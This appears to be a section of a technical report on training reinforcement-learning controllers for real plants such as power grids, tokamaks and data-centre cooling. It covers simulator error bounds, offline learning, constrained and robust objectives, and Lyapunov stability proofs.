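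This approach is harder to apply to switching, because nobody can calculate the best arrangement of a large grid. MARL2GRID-TR calls direct imitation infeasible because human operators cannot solve the problem optimally either, but that seems too pessimistic. A simulator can score many possible actions, and a policy can learn to imitate the ones that work well, even if none is the best possible. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, trained a policy of this kind that outperformed reinforcement learning baselines, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the period to September 2025.

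AI4REALNET also plans to test how well operators work with such tools. By September 2025 it had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. The planned tests with operators use simulated environments and cover the operators' workload and trust as well as the state of the grid. CORDIS gives no results from operators. The project's software for grids, AINETUS, includes reinforcement learning policies and a component that predicts when a policy is about to fail. Bessa, the project's coordinator, listed integration on a computer at RTE for April 2026 in a presentation titled *AINETUS*. The software is now open source, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes it as a source of recommendations for operators.

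The Dutch grid company TenneT already has a tool of this type, GridOptions, in its control room. It recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines, and operators decide whether to use them (Koster, 2025, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*). A policy that only makes recommendations can do little harm, but it also learns nothing about the actions that operators reject. The same is true of "shadow mode", which MARL2GRID-TR recommends before wider use. In shadow mode, a policy receives live data and chooses actions that nobody carries out, so engineers still need a simulator to judge what those actions would have done.

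A microgrid, a small local network with its own generation and storage, would suit live trials better than a large grid because a mistake would affect fewer people. Even there, researchers often prefer simulation. Salaorni, Restelli and Trovò (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, trained a policy to store and trade electricity using past data from Italy and a simulated battery. The policy outperformed fixed rules and earlier reinforcement learning methods in these tests. The simulation included battery ageing, which a learner on real equipment might need years to observe.

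## How far can simulators and recorded data replace exploration?

Developers who cannot explore on a real car, printer or grid can train a controller in a simulator, as Gigaflow's developers did, or on records of past operation. A simulator's errors can build up over a run, and records cover only what earlier controllers did. Controllers trained in these ways have still run fusion experiments and cooled working data centres.

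### How simulator errors build up

Let $\delta$ be the largest error in any probability that the simulator assigns to the outcome of a single step. A simulated run and a real run that have agreed so far can then be paired so that they also agree at the next step with probability at least $1-\delta$. Over $H$ steps,

$$P(\text{the runs differ}) \;\le\; 1-(1-\delta)^H \;\le\; H\delta$$

Over 1,000 steps, $\delta = 0.0001$ gives an $H\delta$ of 10%. With $\delta = 0.001$, $H\delta$ is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed that. The middle expression is tighter and gives 63% for the same $\delta$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this expression to bound the error in predicted reward, and proves that no better bound is possible in general. In the paper's worst case, the real plant stays in a good state forever, while the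 simulated one has a small chance at each step of falling into a bad state and staying there.

Under these bounds, guaranteeing safety requires a very accurate simulator. With $\delta = 0.0001$, a policy that never crashes in the simulator could still crash in almost 10% of real runs of 1,000 steps. To show that it crashes in fewer than one run in 10,000, an engineer would need a $\delta$ below one in ten million. Checking directly that $\delta$ is this small, even for a single state and action, would take about 30 million real trials.

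Errors in total reward can grow even faster, with the square of the run's length. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step $t$ can be wrong by at most $t\delta$, and adding these errors over $H$ steps gives about $H^2\delta/2$. For this reason, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

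The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A simulator that always places a car 1 mm too far to the left never produces exactly the real outcome, so its $\delta$ is 1, but the error would hardly matter to a steering policy. Feedback often keeps such errors small, so a simulator that is useless for forecasting a long run can still be good enough to train a controller. For example, a simulator of the small plant from the first section, $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k$, might add an error $e$ at every step. If the real and simulated plants receive the same prearranged commands, the gap between their states grows to about $187e$ after 20 steps. If both follow the rule $u = -0.7x$, the gap never exceeds $2e$.

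### Why policies exploit a simulator's faults

A policy can score well in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator is wrong, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The top score will be about 3.2 points too high. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the simulator's error, because the simulator may score the first too high and the second too low.

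The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the plant. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) attributes it to the simulator's imperfect physics and to drift in the real machine from temperature, wear or radiation damage. Engineers have two standard remedies. In system identification, they fit the simulator's parameters to measurements from the plant, as Lin and colleagues did with one printed layer. In domain randomisation, they vary the parameters from run to run, so that a policy that relies on one exact value scores poorly. A fitted model goes out of date as the machine drifts, whereas randomisation can allow for drift if the range of parameters is wide enough.

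Neither remedy covers an effect that the simulator's equations leave out. For example, Lin and colleagues' heat model could not have reproduced the flow of molten metal with any value of heat conductivity. Randomising over a wide range can also make the policy perform worse on the real plant, because the policy must allow for many plants unlike it. Randomisation usually maximises the average score over the range, so a policy can still fail at some values inside it.

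### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, with no new trials. Many methods estimate a value $Q(x,u)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting well from then on. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $x'$, they move $Q(x,u)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u')$$

The maximum covers every possible action, including untried ones, whose values the neural network has to extrapolate. Some of these estimates will be too high. The maximum selects these overestimates, and repeated updates pass the error back to earlier states. An ordinary learner would try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action.

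For example, suppose a cooling system's log contains only fan speeds between 60% and 80%, and the slower speeds saved power without overheating the servers. A network that extends this trend might rate 20% as the best speed, although the servers would overheat.

The usual correction is pessimism. One version subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of times $n(x,u)$ that the log contains the action in similar states:

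$$Q(x,u) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(x,u)}}$$

With $c = 10$, an action with an estimated value of 50 and 100 records scores 49, while an action with an estimated value of 55 but only one record scores 45, so the policy prefers the first. Other methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or take the maximum estimated value over those actions only.

Pessimism stops the policy from relying on guesses, but it can't supply the missing information. If two plants respond identically to every recorded action, they produce the same log, and any algorithm will treat them alike. For example, under the rule $u = -0.7x$, the small plant is indistinguishable from one with a factor of 1.9 and an input twice as strong. A stronger rule, $u = -1.5x$, would settle the first plant, because $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$, but would make the second swing ever more widely, because $1.9 - 2\times1.5 = -1.1$. However long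 the log is, it can't show which would happen.

Logs from real plants, including grids, tend to cover a narrow range of operating conditions because the operators' job is to keep conditions steady. For instance, a cooling controller that works well rarely lets the temperature change.

### Plasma controllers trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so an untrained policy would lose control of it almost immediately. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies in a physics simulator and ran them on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, without further training. Each policy used about 90 magnetic and current measurements to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Training used 5,000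 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the position of the boundary, compared with the 5 kA and 2 cm that the researchers had considered reasonable aims. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds. Some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, stayed off target by a steady amount.

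Much of the preparation went into narrowing the sim-to-real gap. The researchers measured the delays and noise in the sensors and power supplies and added them to the simulator. They varied the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments. They also ended any simulated run that reached conditions the simulator was known to model poorly, and gave it a large penalty. This removes the incentive to exploit the simulator's known faults, but not unknown ones.

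A one-second run has 10,000 steps, so $H\delta$ is below 10% only if $\delta$ is below 0.00001. Nobody showed that the simulator was that accurate. The policies probably succeeded because they could correct small errors 10,000 times a second.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, did similar work on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their results show how much the choice of randomisation matters. For the first session, they varied the simulated plasma's starting temperature, but the plasma then cooled during every simulated run. When the real plasma was strongly heated, one controller held its centre in place but let its outer boundary move much closer to the wall. Errors in shape generally grew with the plasma's pressure.

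For the second session, the researchers kept the temperature and density profiles constant within each simulated run and varied them between runs. The new controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm, and did equally well at all the pressures tested. One point on the boundary was still typically about 4 cm too high or too low. Its height depends on the distribution of current at the plasma's edge, which the researchers had not controlled in training.

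More recent work changes the simulator's equations as well as its parameters. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy with one model of heat transport and report that control remained robust when they tested it with two others, without retraining. When they added a bias to one of the measurements, the policy steered the false reading back towards its target. A feedback controller should do this, but it leaves the true value off target by about the size of the bias. All of these tests were in simulation.

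*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV itself with a different kind of neural-network controller, but leaves routine operation with it to future work.

### Policies that did worse on transfer

When no good physics simulator exists, researchers can learn a simulator from recorded data. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) did this for plasma rotation in the DIII-D tokamak in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*. The rotation varies from the plasma's centre to its edge. They trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past shots (single plasma experiments), or roughly 20 hours of plasma. They then used PPO to train a policy, with a randomly chosen network as the simulator for each run.

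In the learned simulator, the policy followed its targets well. On the real DIII-D tokamak, it adjusted the heating and gas sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed consistently off target. Sonker and colleagues attribute this mainly to the measurements, because the networks had learned from smooth profiles calculated after each shot, while the policy received noisy live estimates during the experiment. The learned simulator also did not model actuator delays, some heating equipment malfunctioned on the day, and DIII-D had gone through several upgrades during the decade covered by the data.

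Before this test, the researchers had compared 13 methods in the learned simulator. PPO had the lowest error, 29.5, while simple imitation of past shots had an error of 36.5 and two well-known pessimistic methods, CQL and MOPO, had errors of 80.8 and 84.6. Sonker and colleagues conclude that pessimism made policies too cautious when data were scarce. That may be right, but the comparison favours PPO. The researchers trained and evaluated PPO on the same 25 networks, so the comparison could not expose a policy that exploited the networks' faults, which pessimism is meant to prevent.

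Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, studied a clearer failure. In an earlier shot, a learned controller took over from a PID controller and the plasma drifted off target, although the controller had stayed within tolerance in its learned simulator. To find out why, the researchers used a physics solver in place of the real machine. They generated four sets of 5,000 runs, trained a simulator on each, trained PPO policies in those simulators, and tested every policy six times on the solver:

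| What varied in the data | Prediction error | Tests completed | Average share of each test completed | Tests completed when training added action noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither physics nor target current | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 1 of 6 |

The simulator with the best predictions did not produce the best controller. Its policy lasted 43% of the time in its worst test, compared with 94% for the policy from the data that varied only the physics. One likely reason is that the prediction error was measured on runs under the controller that had collected the data, and a new policy takes the plasma to other states.

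Adding noise to the actions during training, which engineers often hope will make a policy more robust, cut the number of completed tests from 19 to 5. The researchers trained only one policy for each case, so the small differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The effect of noise is much larger, but it comes from a single noise setting.

### Learning to cool data centres

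Data-centre cooling is slower than plasma control and tolerates errors better, so it allows some exploration on the real plant. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google, describes an early case, in which a controller set the fans and water valves of dozens of cooling units on a large server floor. The controller began with no useful model, so for three hours it moved each fan and valve in small random steps within a range that past data had shown to be safe. The researchers fitted a linear model to the results, and the controller used it to plan ahead, updating the plan every 30 seconds. The model needed little data because the researchers assumed that each unit affects only nearby sensors and that units in similar positions behave alike.

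The researchers also fitted the same kind of model to a week of ordinary logs, 56 times as much data as the exploration had produced. The existing controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship from the logs without learning what the fans and valves do. A third model used three hours of data from a controller that always chose the action that looked best at the time. Each model then ran the cooling for about a day. Under roughly comparable conditions, the average cost of power and water, in arbitrary units, was 110 for the model fitted to exploration data, 118 for the one fitted to logs and 140 for the third.

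Lazic and colleagues estimated that their controller could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the existing controllers. The incoming water was cooler on average while the existing controllers ran, and the researchers say a precise figure needs longer experiments.

Later projects have relied more on recorded data. In 2022, researchers working with the building-services company Trane reported live trials in two commercial buildings. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they trained the policy offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) puts the energy savings at about 9% and 13%.

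The strongest result so far is in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A policy trained on the operating records of a commercial data centre controlled the centre's cooling units in experiments totalling 2,000 hours. It saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking a safety or operating limit. But 2,000 hours without a violation shows only, with 95% confidence, that violations happen fewer than about 13 times a year.

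Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such records are narrow and partly compensate with physics. Their model links each sensor to the sensors and cooling units around it, and its predictions forwards and backwards in time must be consistent. Training penalizes the policy for straying far from the recorded data or breaking this consistency. These assumptions allow a little extrapolation beyond the records, but only as far as the assumptions hold.

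Evidence from deployment is still rare, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that it has not kept pace with the algorithms. For example, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State system that trains its policy in a virtual data centre, so the 25% saving is a projection.

### How to spend a little real data

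Some of the most useful real data require no exploration. Degrave and colleagues estimated sensor noise from a period when the plasma was steady. A similar check of the live signals can reveal a mismatch like the one on DIII-D before a policy depends on them. Fixing the mismatch may be harder, since Sonker and colleagues tried to train a model on the live estimates and found them too noisy for it to learn well.

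An engineer can learn the dynamics far better from a few deliberate movements than from a long record of steady operation. Suppose the engineer knows the effect of the control and knows that the small plant's factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, but wants a more exact estimate. If disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the rule $u = -0.7x$ keeps the state at a typical distance of 0.07 from zero. After 100 steps, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, hardly better than the original range. If the controller holds the state near 0.3, which is safe for any factor in that range, the standard error after 100 steps is about 0.02. The cautious rule would need about 20 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

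Once a policy exists, the simulator's accuracy matters most in the states that the policy visits, so it makes sense to run the policy briefly on the plant, compare the results with the simulator, and correct the simulator before training again. The two sessions on DIII-D roughly followed this pattern, since the first revealed errors that grew with pressure and the second used policies from a revised simulation. After their three hours of exploration, Lazic and colleagues updated their model only when a measurement differed from its prediction by more than two standard deviations, so that long steady periods did not outweigh the informative data.

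Engineers can also fine-tune the policy directly on real data. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* recommends this when real data are expensive but possible to collect. Fine-tuning usually needs far fewer trials than learning from scratch, but each update can change the policy's behaviour on the plant in untested ways.

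## What do safety constraints and worst-case objectives guarantee?

Engineers can include safety in the learning objective in two main ways. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the policy's expected cost. A robust Markov decision process scores each policy by how it would perform under the worst dynamics the engineer considers plausible. The guarantees from both usually apply only to the average over many runs, and neither method ensures safety during learning.

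### A price on cost

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. The robot committed a great many violations when the penalty was 1 per violation, and when the penalty was raised to 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

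The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The method gives cost a price $\lambda \ge 0$ and works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

In each round, the learner runs the current policy and measures its average cost. It then changes the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC can do. Finally, it updates the price with a step size $\alpha$:

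$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and can fall when the cost is safely below it.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, or slowly, for a reward of 1 and no cost. The limit on average cost is 1, so the best permitted policy drives fast half the time and earns an average reward of 1.5. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on cost, driving fast is worth $2 - 2\lambda$, which is more than the 1 for driving slowly as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.2, the robot drives fast when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.6 it switches to driving slowly, which brings $\lambda$ back to 0.4, and it then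 keeps alternating between fast and slow. The average cost settles at the limit, but every second policy has a cost of 2, twice the limit.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show that a standard method oscillates on a similar problem with two choices. They point out that the usual guarantees, including Liu and colleagues' "zero violation" result, cover only a random mixture of all the policies from training, so any single policy may break the limit badly. Their method gives a guarantee for the final policy. It adds a bonus for randomness so that the policy shifts gradually between options. But their bound on the number of policy updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11.

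### Why training breaks the limit

The standard method raises the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost, only after a policy has broken the limit, so it needs violations to work. The multiplier also lags behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that this is because it is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, and peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit. As the multiplier falls, the policy takes more risks, and the cost rises above the limit again.

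Their remedy is to set the price as a PID controller would, from the present violation and its rate of change as well as the total. If $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$, then

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{i\le k} e_i + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big)$$

This damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the PID version is very sensitive to its settings. It adds a running estimate of other influences on the cost and reports up to 74% fewer violations on simulated tasks. The method also starts with the limit at the untrained policy's cost and tightens it gradually, so it tolerates early violations by design. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses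 a penalty weight that can rise while the average cost is still under the limit. This makes sense for a real plant, but an untrained policy may already be over the limit in the first round.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is designed to keep every policy during training from exceeding the cost limit by much. It uses data from the current policy to predict how small changes would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy within a "trust region" close to the current one. The trust region matters because the data come from states that the current policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no permitted change would fix it, CPO ignores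 reward and only reduces cost. It recalculates the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at every update, so the weight does not lag.

If $\delta$ is the largest permitted average distance between the two policies (measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities), the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

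Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, that the new policy can cause through its choice of a single action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_c$ exceeds about 0.07. A smaller trust region would tighten the bound but slow learning. Achiam and colleagues accept that steps with a full guarantee would be too small to be practical.

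In their simulations, CPO did better than the bound suggests. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks, while the Lagrangian method's cost rose sharply when the four-legged robot learned to run. However, Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, cite a later comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. CPO's stronger theory has therefore not given it a clear advantage in practice.

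### What an average hides

As the first section showed, a limit of 1 on the average cost allows both a policy that costs 1 in every episode and one that costs 100 in one episode out of a hundred. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates the two by averaging only the worst episodes. For a cost $C$ and the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

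For the worst 5% of episodes, the first policy has a CVaR of 1. In the second policy's worst 5%, one episode in five costs 100 and the others cost nothing, so its CVaR is 20. A CVaR limit of 1 would rule out the second policy.

A CVaR limit also bounds the cost of most individual episodes. If the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 1, then at least 95% of all episodes have a cost of at most 1. A limit of 1 on the average over all episodes doesn't guarantee this, because 99% of them could have a cost of 1.01 if the rest had a cost of zero. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with a trust region like CPO's.

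CVaR can still miss very rare disasters. A policy with a cost of 100 in one of every 10,000 episodes, and 0 otherwise, has a CVaR of only 0.2 over the worst 5% of episodes. An engineer could use the worst 0.01% instead, but would then have only about one episode in every 10,000 from which to estimate CVaR.

Another approach sets a limit for each state instead of one for the whole episode. A neural network then computes the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network may also assign high weights to safe states near a hazard. The paper proposes a way to stabilise such networks.

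### Crashes during training in simulated driving

Few studies report how much harm a method does while it learns. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports this for simulated driving among cars that react to the learner. Its method, COX-Q, is a version of SAC that limits exploration. Where the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions predicted to reduce cost without reducing reward. It also uses several neural networks to predict the whole range of possible costs, not just the average.

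They trained each method for 512,000 steps in each of three scenarios (overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction), then tested it on 2,000 episodes of each. Added up over the three scenarios, the collisions and departures from the road were:

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test episodes | Test episodes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID price | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
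| SAC with a price | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL (SAC with cautious cost estimates) | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC (exploration without a cost limit) | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest unsafe events in testing. In training, it had less than half as many as ORAC, the closest method in the tests. ORAC also often failed to finish, especially when overtaking. But CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

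No method came close to meeting the cost limit. Each unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which, ignoring discounting, allows about one event per 1,000 episodes. In testing, COX-Q had 23 per 1,000. About three quarters of these came from overtaking, where the simulated cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Li and colleagues chose a nearly zero limit to push the cost as low as possible, and they expected the policy's cost to stay above it throughout training.

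In a separate set of navigation tasks with rare hazards, the methods underestimated costs early in training and broke their limits. Li and colleagues consider this underestimation a bigger obstacle than how the methods explore. A learner that starts without data has to run into hazards before it can predict their costs. The constrained agents in RL2Grid, the power-grid benchmark, also broke their limits.

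### Planning for the worst plausible plant

A CMDP has a single set of dynamics, but an engineer with limited data can't be sure what they are. A robust Markov decision process replaces them with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains all the dynamics that the engineer considers plausible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of all transition probabilities within some distance of the observed frequencies, with a smaller distance for transitions that have more observations. The aim is the policy with the best worst case:

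$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big]$$

Theorists often describe this as a game against an adversary who picks the dynamics after seeing the policy.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. Its expected reward is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$ at a success rate of 0.95, but −1 at a rate of 0.90. If the true rate could be anywhere between the two, the action's robust value is −1, so a cautious action that always gives 2 is the better choice under a worst-case objective. The risky action is better only if the lowest plausible success rate is above about 0.927.

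The robust objective takes the worst case over the dynamics but still averages over random outcomes. If the success rate is known to be exactly 0.95, the risky action scores better under this objective, even though it fails one time in 20. If failure means an injury, the engineer still needs a constraint or a risk measure. CVaR can also be seen as a worst case over probabilities. For the worst 5%, it equals the highest average cost an adversary could cause by making any outcome up to 20 times as likely. In the earlier example, the adversary would raise the probability of the episode that costs 100 from 1% to 20%, which gives the same CVaR of 20.

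### Why the uncertainty set usually has to factor

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof uses a plant that moves around a network and earns a reward at only one point. In the worst case, the plant stays away from that point for as long as possible, ideally by visiting every other point once before it returns. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is a known NP-hard problem.

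Most research therefore assumes that the set factors by state and action, or is "rectangular". This means that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains. The problem then splits into small ones, and the best worst-case value $V(x)$ of each state satisfies

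$$V(x) = \max_u\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{x,u}}\;\Big[r(x,u) + \gamma\sum_{x'} p(x')\,V(x')\Big]$$

A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for $V$ and applying the formula repeatedly. Sets that factor only by state are also tractable, although the best policy may then have to be randomized.

Factoring can make the worst case unrealistically bad. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and each leg earns a reward of 10 with a tailwind and 0 with a headwind. The round trip earns 10 whichever way the wind blows. But a rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which would reduce the total to 0, so a robust policy would choose a guaranteed reward of 1 over the trip.

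### How data reduce the caution

More data shrink the uncertainty set. If the risky action has succeeded in 95 of 100 trials, a rough 95% interval for its success rate is 0.907 to 0.993. At the lower end the action is worth about −0.2, so the robust policy chooses the cautious one. After 380 successes in 400 trials, the interval is 0.929 to 0.971. The risky action is then worth about 2.15 at the lower end, slightly more than the cautious action, so the robust policy chooses it.

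But those 400 trials include 20 failures at −100 each. A robust policy that always takes the cautious action gathers no data about the risky one, so its uncertainty about the risky action never shrinks. If the true success rate is 0.95, the policy loses an average of 2.5 per decision for as long as it runs. Someone has to collect the missing data another way, such as in a simulator or on scrap parts.

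Larger problems also need wider intervals. To be 95% confident that 100 intervals all contain the true values, an engineer has to make each about 1.8 times as wide, or collect about three times as much data to keep the same width. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that sets built from such intervals are larger than necessary, because the engineer needs a guarantee about the policy's reward, which can hold even if some of the true probabilities lie outside the set. Petrik and Russell use prior knowledge to choose smaller sets that give the same guarantee.

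According to Grand-Clément, the policy earns at least its calculated worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the true dynamics. If the true dynamics lie outside the set, the policy may still do well, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose the 400 trials took place on dry roads, and rain lowers the success rate to 0.85. The robust policy still chooses the risky action, which is now worth −6.5 instead of the guaranteed 2.15 or more. More trials on dry roads would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 0.85.

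An engineer may want to combine both kinds of protection by setting cost limits that hold under all plausible dynamics. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that with several such limits, deciding whether any policy satisfies them is NP-hard, even when the set of plausible dynamics factors by state and action. They also refute earlier claims that a common method, which improves the policy in small steps against the current worst case, always finds a nearly optimal robust policy. In their counterexample, with three states and two possible dynamics, the method stays near a policy whose worst-case cost is 0.505, although another policy's is 0.1. If the set factors, an engineer can still efficiently calculate a given policy's worst-case costs and compare them with the limits, however the policy was found.

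## Can a learning controller be proved stable?

The cost limits and worst-case rewards of the previous section apply to averages over many runs. A proof of stability shows that on every run from a stated set of starting states, the plant will reach its target, or a small band around it, and stay there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning does not provide such a proof by itself. Engineers can add one, but so far mostly for plants with simple dynamics or only a few states.

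### Why a high reward is not enough

For now, we leave the disturbance $w_k$ out of the small plant from the first section, $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k$. Each run starts at 0.01 and lasts 50 steps, and each step earns a reward of $1 - x^2$. The rule $u = -0.15x$ is too weak and lets the state grow by 5% a step, but it still earns 49.87 of a possible 50. If the run continued, the plant would leave the safe set at step 95.

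Longer runs would reveal this rule's flaw, but discounting can make even the best possible policy unstable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the cost of each step is $x^2 + 1000u^2$, which penalizes control effort heavily. The policy with the lowest total discounted cost lets the state grow by about 3.6% a step, because the discount shrinks later costs faster than the growing state increases them.

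### What a Lyapunov function proves

The region of attraction of a policy is a set of starting states from which the plant converges to its target without ever leaving the set. Simulation can't establish such a region, since it would take infinitely many runs of infinite length. A Lyapunov function $V$ replaces them with a check on a single step:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(x_{k+1}) < V(x_k)$$

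If $V$ falls from every state with $V(x) \le c$ except the target, those states form a region of attraction. $V$ can't rise above $c$, so the plant can't leave the region, and under mild continuity conditions it must approach the target. The region's boundary has to be a level of $V$ because if $V$ falls everywhere in a square, for example, the plant may still leave the square and reach states that nobody has checked.

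Under the rule $u = -0.9x$, the small plant follows $x_{k+1} = 0.3x_k + w_k$. Without disturbances, $V = x^2$ falls to 9% of its previous value at each step. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the state ends up within about $0.1/(1-0.3) \approx 0.14$ of zero, compared with 0.2 under $u = -0.7x$.

This calculation holds only for $|x|$ up to about 0.28, because beyond that the rule's output would exceed the control limit of 0.25. The controller then applies the maximum control, and the worst disturbance takes a positive state $x$ to $1.2x - 0.15$. This is smaller than $x$ as long as $x$ is below 0.75, so $V = x^2$ still falls. The capped rule therefore settles the plant from anywhere inside the recoverable set.

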